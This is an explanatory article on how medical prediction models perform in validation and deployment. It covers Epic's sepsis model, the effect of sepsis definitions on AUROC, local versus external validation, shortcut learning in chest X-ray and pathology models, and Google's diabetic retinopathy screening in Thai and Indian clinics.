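For the per-patient figure, Tuttle and colleagues took each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, and everyone else's highest score from the whole stay. The eight-hour window leaves out any false alarms that a septic patient set off earlier. The method also favours the model because half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so their scores had little time to rise. In the Michigan study of version 1, where patients without sepsis stayed for days, using the highest score probably worked against the model.

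For the per-prediction figure, the researchers started two hours after admission. Every hour, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged these, giving more weight to hours with more patients. This method compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Giving higher scores early on can by itself make a model look better when early and late scores are pooled, because 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission.

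Other per-prediction results for version 2 are much higher than 0.62. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Both pooled the predictions and used tuned models, whereas Tufts ran Epic's untuned version. The lack of tuning may not be the main reason for the gap, since the untuned model's per-patient AUROC of 0.86 is well within the tuned models' range.

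A hospital should choose which unit to count based on what it wants staff to do. Wong and colleagues calculate that, at the thresholds in the table, staff would have to check 4 to 8 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. That may be acceptable for a watchlist. Finding one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours takes 21 to 35 alerts, and within 4 hours it takes 24 to 69, which is a lot to ask of a nurse who must respond to each one.

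Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the per-prediction AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later become septic, silenced the alerts that would have come at the right time. Wong and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour mute and found far fewer alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

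### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues scored one set of predictions against three definitions of sepsis. Besides AUROC, they calculated average precision, roughly the PPV averaged over thresholds from strictest to most lenient.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 (Medicare) | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
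| Adult Sepsis Event (CDC) | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The model, the patients and the scores were identical in all three rows. Changing the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC by 0.09, nearly as much as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of the four health systems. The definition under which the model did best also depends on the measure. The model was best at separating patients who met SEP-1, which requires signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction, from the rest. But few patients met SEP-1, so a larger share of the alerts were false. Sepsis-3 had the most cases and was also the definition used to train the model.

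The definition of sepsis also changes the apparent warning time. The median was 4.5 hours under SEP-1, 3.4 under Sepsis-3 and 1.4 under the CDC definition, because each places the onset of sepsis at a different event. Even studies that use the same definition can apply it differently. Wong and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both used Sepsis-3, but Wong's group measured organ dysfunction with the full score and Tuttle's group used a short bedside version. If a hospital compares published AUROCs without checking the definitions, the differences it finds may come more from the definitions than from the models.

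### No model is validated once and for all

Van Calster and colleagues conclude from such differences that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and both change over time.

Their example of the third is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. Over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the model's average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would not have noticed the growing gap. Change can also be sudden. Jercich's *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows* reports that daily alerts from version 1 at 24 hospitals rose by 43% around the arrival of COVID-19, even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling elective surgery,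 according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Some of the extra alerts may have been appropriate, since the remaining patients were probably sicker, but staff still had to deal with them.

Van Calster and colleagues want many more external validations, in varied places, to measure how much performance varies. One model for deaths from COVID-19 had an average AUROC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. From the variation between groups, researchers calculated that a new site should expect an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.87. Actual deaths there could be between 0.23 and 1.89 times the predicted number. A hospital that knows these ranges will not mistake the average for a forecast of its own result. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local validation before any hospital starts using a model.

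Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that external validation has become the final test by default, because studies of a model's usefulness are rare, and that researchers often choose external data for its availability. Many models also use operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care. They would want to know how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They see Epic's decision to tune its sepsis model at each hospital as implicit acceptance of their view.

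Under one proposal, a hospital first tests a model on its own past records, then runs it silently, tunes it on data from the silent period, and repeats the validation regularly after launch. Software companies already monitor and retrain their models this way.

The four systems differed so much that there is a strong case for testing locally, but there is a weaker one for dropping external validation. A hospital choosing between products has no local results yet, and it can use other hospitals' results to rule out a poor one. The 2021 Michigan study gave hundreds of hospitals reason to doubt version 1 before they had tested it themselves.

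Repeated validation also gets harder once a model is in use, because clinicians' responses to alerts can alter the labels. Hospitals may not be able to return to silent testing. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. A hospital also needs fresh cases for each validation, because data it has used for tuning cannot serve as an independent test.

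*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes the middle position that the validation a model needs depends on where it will be used. A hospital that builds a model for itself may need only local tests followed by a silent trial, while a company that sells one to hundreds of hospitals needs evidence from many of them.

### Hospitals with few cases

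Recurring local validation requires enough cases and people to analyse them, and small hospitals may have neither. The Mass General Brigham study included two critical access hospitals, a federal category for small and mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3 in five and a half months. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases. At their average rate, one of these hospitals would need about 11 months to reach 100 cases and nearly two years to reach 200. Under SEP-1, the two hospitals together had 19 cases, so one would need almost five years to reach 100.

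More frequent checks would be too imprecise to detect most problems. A three-month check would include about 28 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so a model whose sensitivity had fallen from 60% to 45% could easily pass.

Tuning needs even more data. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters, which is almost three years of records for a hospital of this size. Youssef and colleagues write that even small amounts of local data can be valuable for tuning, but they give no figures.

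Hospitals are also short of the staff and money needed to test models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 82% of users assessed their models for accuracy. A separate study, summarised by Healthcare Dive, found that only 61% tested models on the hospital's own data. These tests were more common at hospitals with high operating margins or in larger health systems. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* gives possible reasons for skipping them, including cost, a lack of technical capacity and a lack of financial incentives. According to the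 University of Minnesota, rural and critical access hospitals tend to buy models "off the shelf", and the developers may have designed them for very different patients.

Small hospitals that belong to a larger system can share its data. Mass General Brigham trained its model on about 250,000 encounters from across the system, and the model's AUROC at the two critical access hospitals was 0.89, the same as overall. An independent hospital could pool its cases with similar hospitals, although someone would have to organise and pay for that.

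A hospital can do some useful checks without any sepsis cases. By running the model silently for a few weeks, it can count how many alerts a threshold would produce per shift, confirm that laboratory results reach the model, and measure how many patients go without a blood count in the first hour. These checks don't show how many septic patients the model would miss. For that, a small independent hospital has to rely on external validations at similar hospitals, which is a good reason to keep publishing them.

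## Shortcuts learned from training data

Some models do worse at a new hospital because they learned a shortcut instead of learning to recognise the disease.

### How a shortcut raises the score

Training adjusts an image-classifying network's weights to reduce its errors, and it uses no medical knowledge. If a scanner's marking appears mostly on images of sick patients, relying on the marking reduces errors, so the network will tend to rely on it, especially if the marking is easier to detect than the disease. Randomly splitting the images into training and test sets leaves this pattern in both, so the score drops only on images where the marking and the disease no longer go together.

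Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is a well-studied example. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a network had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the network did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis. Like the antibiotic orders in Epic's sepsis model, the drain results from a doctor's earlier decision.

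### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's network for external testing. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff used for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted an image as pneumonia when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

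The table gives each network's AUROC on new images.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two halves separately. In the pooled set, about 92% of the cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the non-cases from the NIH. In nearly three quarters of the pairs of a case and a non-case, a network could therefore rank the two correctly just by recognising the hospital. If it ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and guessed when both came from the same place, its AUROC would be

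0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

Zech's group tried this rule, which ignores the X-ray entirely, and got 0.861.

The images contained enough information to identify the hospital they came from, even though the networks were never given its name. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided the images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that subtle differences in how the hospitals take, process and compress images were also clues.

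To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
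| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the network did on held-out images from the same two hospitals. Its scores on the Indiana images fell, though these scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals still had the highest AUROC in Indiana, so pooling the data did not clearly harm the network, but it made the network look much better on the internal test than it really was. Reporting the AUROC for each hospital separately would have revealed most of this exaggeration.

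The problem can also occur within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two areas used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. A model could therefore pass local validation while partly ranking patients by where in the hospital they are.

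### COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, many research groups took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any consistent difference between the collections perfectly separated positive images from negative ones. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from the NIH. Networks trained on it did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

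The researchers tested several other possible explanations for the drop. Simpler models had just as large a drop. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on the Spanish images did poorly on the first dataset too, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

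The most direct evidence comes from editing the images. When DeGrave and colleagues replaced an image's left-right marker with the style more common in positive images, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image, which imitated a difference in how patients were positioned, also raised the odds.

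External validation can miss such shortcuts if they also work at the new hospital. In both datasets, the networks could identify a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, it raises the external score too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, so even the halved external score overstated how well the networks detected it.

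Two large reviews found that most studies were weak. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) examined the first 66 models, rated all of them at high or unclear risk of bias, and recommended none for use. One imaging model had an AUROC of 0.996 in an external validation that took its cases from China and its controls from the US. A network might achieve that just by recognising which country an image came from, as the pneumonia study shows.

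By the final version of the review in 2022, Wynants and colleagues had counted 731 new models or validations. Their last assessment covered only the 606 that dealt with prognosis, because diagnostic tests had become widely available. They rated 545 of these at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. The most common flaws were too few patients (67%) and inappropriate or incomplete performance evaluation (56%). AUROCs in the low-risk studies ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in development and from 0.56 to 0.78 in external validation. Five models, including QCovid and the ISARIC4C Deterioration model, performed adequately in low-risk studies.

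*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed only COVID-19 models that used chest X-rays or CT scans. The search found 2,212 papers, of which 61 were relevant and well enough documented for a detailed review. (The published version counts 62, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Image-Based Machine Learning Models for COVID-19 Diagnosis Not Suitable for Clinical Use*.) The reviewers judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use. Of the 61 papers, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect and 47 reported only internal validation. Thirteen reported external validation, but one of those used test data already in its training set.

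Several papers used X-rays of children as the images without COVID-19, so a network could score well by telling children from adults. Others used public collections that anyone could contribute to, so nobody could confirm that the patients labelled positive had the disease. When a model has a high risk of bias, its reported accuracy does not show whether it would work or fail in a hospital.

Better data collection helps prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative images. COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, had both shortcuts, while three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither. One of the three, BIMCV, was the source of DeGrave's Spanish positive images. Networks trained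 on those images combined with negative images from another collection still failed elsewhere. A test that finds no shortcut therefore applies only to the kind of shortcut it tests for and the combination of images tested.

### Equal test scores, different models

In the pneumonia study, the shortcut improved the held-out score, so any network trained the same way would tend to learn it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but work in different ways. The test set then does not determine which of these models training produces.

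Suppose, for illustration, that every retinal photograph has a value *a* for visible damage and a value *b* for some effect of the camera, and that *a* and *b* happen to be equal in all the training and test images. A model that computes

score = w × a + (1 − w) × b

gives the same scores whatever the value of w, so no amount of held-out data can distinguish w = 1 from w = 0. Now suppose a new camera makes *b* zero for everyone. The model with w = 1 works as before, while the model with w = 0 gives every patient the same score. Which w training arrives at may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights.

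D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a pretrained network to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. All ten were trained on retinal photographs from the US and India, and only the random starting weights for fine-tuning differed. They compared the copies on a standard test set of 3,712 images and on 287 images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. AUROCs varied more between copies on the new camera, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with that camera could therefore get quite different risk estimates depending on which copy it received, and the standard test would not reveal the difference.

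This experiment involved only one new camera type, but the same pattern appeared in other tasks. Fifty copies of a network for classifying everyday photographs had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on normal images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

Developers need stress tests to find such differences. These tests check a model's behaviour under chosen conditions. Developers can compare groups of patients (with and without drains), change the conditions (a new camera) or alter one feature of an image (the left-right marker). Each test depends on someone suspecting a particular weakness, and nobody would have tested for the inverted colours at Mount Sinai before noticing them. Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. When D'Amour's group trained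 100 copies of a language classifier, the copies' results on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated.

Stress test results also apply only to the copy tested. A hospital that retrains a model, even with the same code and data, needs to repeat the tests. Copies that avoid a shortcut can be just as accurate as those that use it. In one language task, the copies' reliance on gender stereotypes about jobs varied widely but was only weakly related to their accuracy. Developers can therefore train several copies and keep the one that does best on the stress tests, often with little loss of accuracy.

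### Large pretrained models

Developers build many newer medical imaging systems by adapting a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many images, to a particular task. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find shortcuts in these systems despite their broader training.

The evidence is clearest in pathology, where models analyse images of tissue. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so their images differ in recognisable ways. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten models it compared strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. Researchers could predict the centre more accurately than the cancer type from the models' internal representations. When a classifier built on these representations got the cancer type wrong, it had confused the image with images of other types from the same centre.

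Encoding the centre does no harm by itself, but it becomes a shortcut if a classifier uses it to predict the disease. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) provides evidence that this happens. Models whose representations depended more on biology than on confounders such as the centre lost less performance to shortcuts. Even in the better models, confounders dominated the representations of some images.

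More training data seems to make models more robust. In a comparison of 20 pathology models summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), robustness correlated with the amount of training data (0.69), though no model was fully robust. Correcting for staining and centre differences did not eliminate the drop in performance across centres. Larger models are not necessarily more robust. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a small model, trained to imitate a larger one, that was more robust than bigger models to changes in stain and scanner.

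The evidence for chest X-rays is more mixed. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model pretrained on images and medical reports, by training simple classifiers on its internal representations. For collapsed lungs, the AUROC was 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without. This gap is far smaller than the earlier one, but it is weak reassurance because within each group either everyone has a drain or nobody does, so the drain cannot help separate sick patients from healthy ones. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the classifiers' confidence was higher for those with drains, which the researchers read as a sign of a shortcut. They advise caution about their results, and three of the five images they inspected with the label "no drain" did contain a drain.

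*RoentMod* (2025) tests for shortcuts by editing real X-rays to add a finding. The results suggest that leading models trained to detect many conditions at once may use one condition as evidence for another, because the two often occur together in the training data.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) explains why a better encoder (the part of the network that turns an image into numbers) does not solve the problem. If collapsed lungs are much more common among patients with drains, a well-calibrated model has to assign those patients a higher risk, and a better encoder only makes the drain easier to detect. The paper proposes corrections that are applied during or after training and leave the encoder unchanged. These corrections outperformed the alternatives by large margins. The experiments used chest drains, a shortcut researchers knew about in 2018.

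## Google's eye-disease screening in Thai clinics

Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy graded eyes in Thai clinics nearly as well as it had graded archived photographs, though commentators often cite it as another model that failed outside the lab. Its problems came from the photographs it rejected and from how its results fitted into the clinics' work.

### Screening before the system

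Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors grade this damage from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, the stage in which fragile new vessels grow. They also look for macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) note in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy go blind within five years. Laser treatment and injections reduce that risk, so finding these patients early matters.

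Thailand has 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retinal specialists, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019). Half of these doctors work in Bangkok, while most patients live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. The health ministry started a national programme in 2013 to screen 60% of diabetic patients, but it reached fewer than half of them in each of its first years.

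Under the existing system, a nurse photographed a patient's eyes at a check-up and looked at the pictures first. Most nurses felt able to spot retinopathy but not to judge its severity. One told Beede and colleagues, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." An ophthalmologist or retinal specialist, usually elsewhere, decided whether the patient needed an examination. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the answers typically took another one to two weeks. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually had an answer within days. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports waits of up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading.

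### The test on archived photographs

The 2019 study gave Google good reason to try its system in these clinics. It compared the model with 13 people who graded photographs for the national programme, one from each health region. Some were ophthalmologists and others were trained nurses or technicians. Of the photographs showing moderate or worse retinopathy, in a set of 25,326, the model caught 97% and the graders caught 74%. The model's specificity was slightly lower (96% against 98%). The graders varied widely, and one region's grader caught only 41%.

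These figures overstate how well both the model and the graders did. Retinal specialists mostly checked photographs on which the model and the grader disagreed. When the two agreed, the researchers generally took the shared answer as correct, so a case that both had missed did not count as a miss. The specialists also checked a sample of the cases on which the two agreed. Extrapolating from that sample lowered the sensitivity to 86% for the model and 61% for the graders, which left the model's lead about the same.

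The study also excluded 4,595 of 29,943 photographs (15%) because the model, the grader or both had judged them too poor to grade. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledged that this may have inflated the model's performance. They had assumed a 20% ungradable rate when they planned the size of the study. But because the study used archived photographs, it couldn't show what a clinic does with a patient whose photograph nobody can grade.

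### Eleven clinics

Over eight months, Google's researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes this fieldwork, which ran alongside a separate study of the model's accuracy.

Nurses had hoped to learn from the system how to read photographs better themselves. Several also wanted it to back up their readings, because doctors tended to dismiss them. "They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues.

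The system often gave no result. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any photograph below a quality threshold, to keep its diagnoses accurate. MIT Technology Review reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs in the clinics. Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% for the Thai trial.

Poor lighting was one of the main reasons. A retinal camera takes its picture through the pupil, which narrows in bright light, so the room needs to be dark unless the nurse dilates the pupil with eye drops. Some clinics took photographs with the ceiling lights on, according to the computer scientist Andrew Ng in *From Proof of Concept to Production*. Nurses were also photographing dozens of patients an hour. Ng mentions one nurse who could not get a single clean picture, took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis from both together. A specialist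 could look at both pictures side by side, but the model takes one photograph at a time.

Nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected photographs, and found rejections especially frustrating when they could see no disease in the picture. The system may still have been right to reject those photographs, because a dark area can hide damage. In the 2019 study, specialists reviewed about a thousand photographs that the model and the regional grader had assessed differently. The specialists agreed with the model 71% of the time on whether retinopathy could be graded.

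The internet connection added delays because the system processed photographs on remote servers. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. At two photographs per patient, sent one after the other, a clinic could screen at most 20 to 30 patients an hour. But one nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. That is 12 minutes per patient, much longer than the uploads usually took, so outages or retakes probably contributed. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that connection problems forced some patients to come back another day.

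A fast result could also cause hardship. Under the old system, patients went home and might hear weeks later that a specialist wanted to see them. With Google's system, a patient at a routine check-up could learn immediately that they needed to travel to a hospital, which for many meant losing a day's pay and finding transport. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study for this reason, and Ng adds that the prospect of an immediate hospital visit put some patients off.

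The system also helped some nurses a great deal by letting them identify positive cases immediately and refer patients sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and said that "with this tool she's unstoppable". Patients mostly did not mind that software was reading their photographs.

Interviews and observation are good at revealing problems like these but do not measure how common they are. The accounts of the fieldwork do not include counts of the patients who stayed away or the nurses who discouraged them. Part of the hardship came from the rules of the research study, which Google changed.

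### One patient's visit

Suppose a 65-year-old woman with diabetes has healthy retinas, but her lenses are slightly cloudy and her photographs come out dim.

Under the process that preceded the system, the nurse takes the photographs, sees nothing abnormal and sends the patient home. The photographs wait in a batch for several weeks until a specialist, who can read them despite their poor quality, replies that she doesn't need an examination. The process is slow, but she doesn't have to do anything beyond attending the check-up.

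With the system, the nurse uploads the photographs and waits. The system rejects one of them, then rejects it again after the nurse retakes it. Under the study's first protocol, an ungradable photograph leads automatically to a referral, so the woman has to see an ophthalmologist at another clinic on another day and loses a day's work, although her eyes are healthy.

The change is a large improvement for a patient with clear photographs and severe retinopathy, because the nurse can have a result in under ten minutes instead of waiting for a specialist's reading, which might have taken ten weeks.

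Google's team changed the protocol after seeing the effect of the automatic referrals. An eye specialist then reviewed each ungradable photograph alongside the patient's medical records before any referral. This spares the woman in the example an unnecessary journey, but she again has to wait for a specialist's reading. It also reduces the time the system can save, because a clinic whose system rejects a fifth of its photographs still needs a specialist to read that fifth.

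The researchers later began holding design workshops at sites where Google planned to introduce the system next, with nurses, camera operators and the specialists who would receive the referrals.

### How accurate the model was in the clinics

Beede and colleagues' fieldwork did not measure how often the model graded eyes correctly. It therefore does not support, as a statement about diagnosis, Engadget's report that the model had shown 90% accuracy in the lab but "didn't perform as well in real life". *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the parallel study, which did measure grading accuracy.

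That study covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its result during the visit. Regional retina specialists also read every photograph as a safety measure. A separate panel of retina specialists determined the correct answers. The table compares the study's results for vision-threatening disease (severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular edema) with those on the archived photographs.

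| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model, archived photographs | 93.6% | 98.2% |
| Regional graders, archived photographs | 63.5% | 99.7% |
| Model, live in clinics | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Retina specialists reading the clinics' photographs | 84.8% | 95.5% |

The model's sensitivity was about two percentage points lower in the clinics than on the archive photographs, and its specificity was about three points lower. Some of the drop may come from a difference in method, since the archive figures are per photograph and the clinic figures are per patient. Either way, the drop is small compared with that of Epic's first sepsis model. Google's model missed 8.6% of patients with vision-threatening disease, while the specialists missed 15.2%. Positive predictive values were similar, at 79% for the model and 76% for the specialists.

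Google and Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok funded the study. Its patients may not have been typical, because it excluded people if neither eye could be photographed or if they had already been diagnosed with serious retinopathy. If nurses discouraged patients who lived far from a hospital from taking part, the study would also have included too few of the people for whom a referral is hardest.

The system referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, macular edema, low visual acuity or ungradable photographs. In the archive, about 12% of graded photographs showed moderate or worse retinopathy and 6% showed macular edema, and many probably showed both. Low visual acuity and ungradable photographs therefore probably account for many of the referrals.

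A referral rate that high could overwhelm Thailand's ophthalmologists. If the country screened 60% of its 4.5 million diabetic patients in a year and referred 31.5% of those screened, about 850,000 people would need an appointment, or roughly 570 for each ophthalmologist, on top of their other patients.

The ophthalmologists Amy Yuan and Aaron Lee raised a similar concern in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), a commentary on the study. More screening may not help if the local health system cannot treat the people found to have the disease. They also pointed out that the study implied, but did not prove, that patients are more likely to follow a referral they receive on the spot. The second readers in the study were retina specialists, unlike the national programme's usual graders, so the model and a human grader together might do worse in routine use.

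### The photographs an accuracy score leaves out

Developers usually calculate accuracy only on photographs that the system accepts, but a clinic has to do something for every patient. If a system rejects a share *r* of cases and is right about a share *a* of the rest, then

share of all cases with a correct result = (1 − r) × a

The model's accuracy in the Thai clinics was 94.7%. As a rough illustration, if it rejected 21% of cases and was 94.7% accurate on the rest, about 75% of all cases would get a correct result. At the lowest and highest rejection rates in the Thai trial, 8% and 39%, the share would be 87% and 58%. Someone comparing the clinics by accuracy alone would miss this difference, because the figure would be 94.7% each time.

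A stricter quality threshold can raise the reported accuracy while making the system less useful. Blurred and dark photographs are the hardest to grade, so rejecting more of them removes likely errors from the calculation. Developers who judge a system by its accuracy on gradable photographs therefore have an incentive to set the threshold high, even though more patients then have to travel and nurses have to retake more pictures.

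The audit by Brant and colleagues measured both accuracy and rejections in routine use. Aravind Eye Hospitals, a hospital group in southern India, had used Google's system to screen about 600,000 patients. The researchers, most of whom worked for Google or its sister company Verily, drew a random sample of photographs about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023. The samples included one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites, a little under 1% of those screened. Three US ophthalmologists graded every photograph.

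On gradable photographs, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative retinopathy. The positive predictive value was 50.7%, as expected from these figures when only 3.7% of patients have the disease. The system graded four of the severe cases as moderate, but moderate cases also get a referral, so every patient with severe or proliferative disease still got one. These results are strong evidence that the model stayed accurate over several years and across three makes of camera.

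The system also rejected 947 of the 4,537 photographs (20.9%), close to the share in Thailand. The ophthalmologists considered only 596 (13.1%) ungradable for retinopathy, so the system rejected at least 351 that they could grade. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set the rejection threshold to favour accurate diagnosis, and that each institution could in principle choose its own.

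The system rejected 947 photographs as ungradable, more than the number on which it found disease that called for a referral. It graded 674 as moderate retinopathy or worse, and adding those with macular edema but no severe or proliferative retinopathy brings the total to at most 906. Under the programme's rules, an ungradable result in either eye meant a referral. Not all of the 947 led to one, because staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used dilating drops if none could be graded. A Thai clinic could copy that routine without changing the model, although the drops take time to work and temporarily blur the patient's vision.

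The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest this is because older patients more often have cloudy eyes and pupils that do not widen fully. The accuracy figures therefore describe a somewhat younger group than the one that came for screening.

Accepting more photographs has its own risks. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a different product, made by Zeiss and developed on photographs that experts took through dilated pupils with table-top cameras. In a house-to-house survey in India, field workers with little training photographed 20,489 eyes through undilated pupils with a handheld camera. The system rejected only 65% of the ungradable photographs. It identified 63% of the eyes with retinopathy that needed a referral, and about 70% of the eyes it flagged did not have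 such retinopathy. The lenient quality check may have contributed to these errors, but the camera and operators also differed from those in development. Still, a clinic that lowers its quality threshold should measure accuracy again on the photographs it newly accepts.

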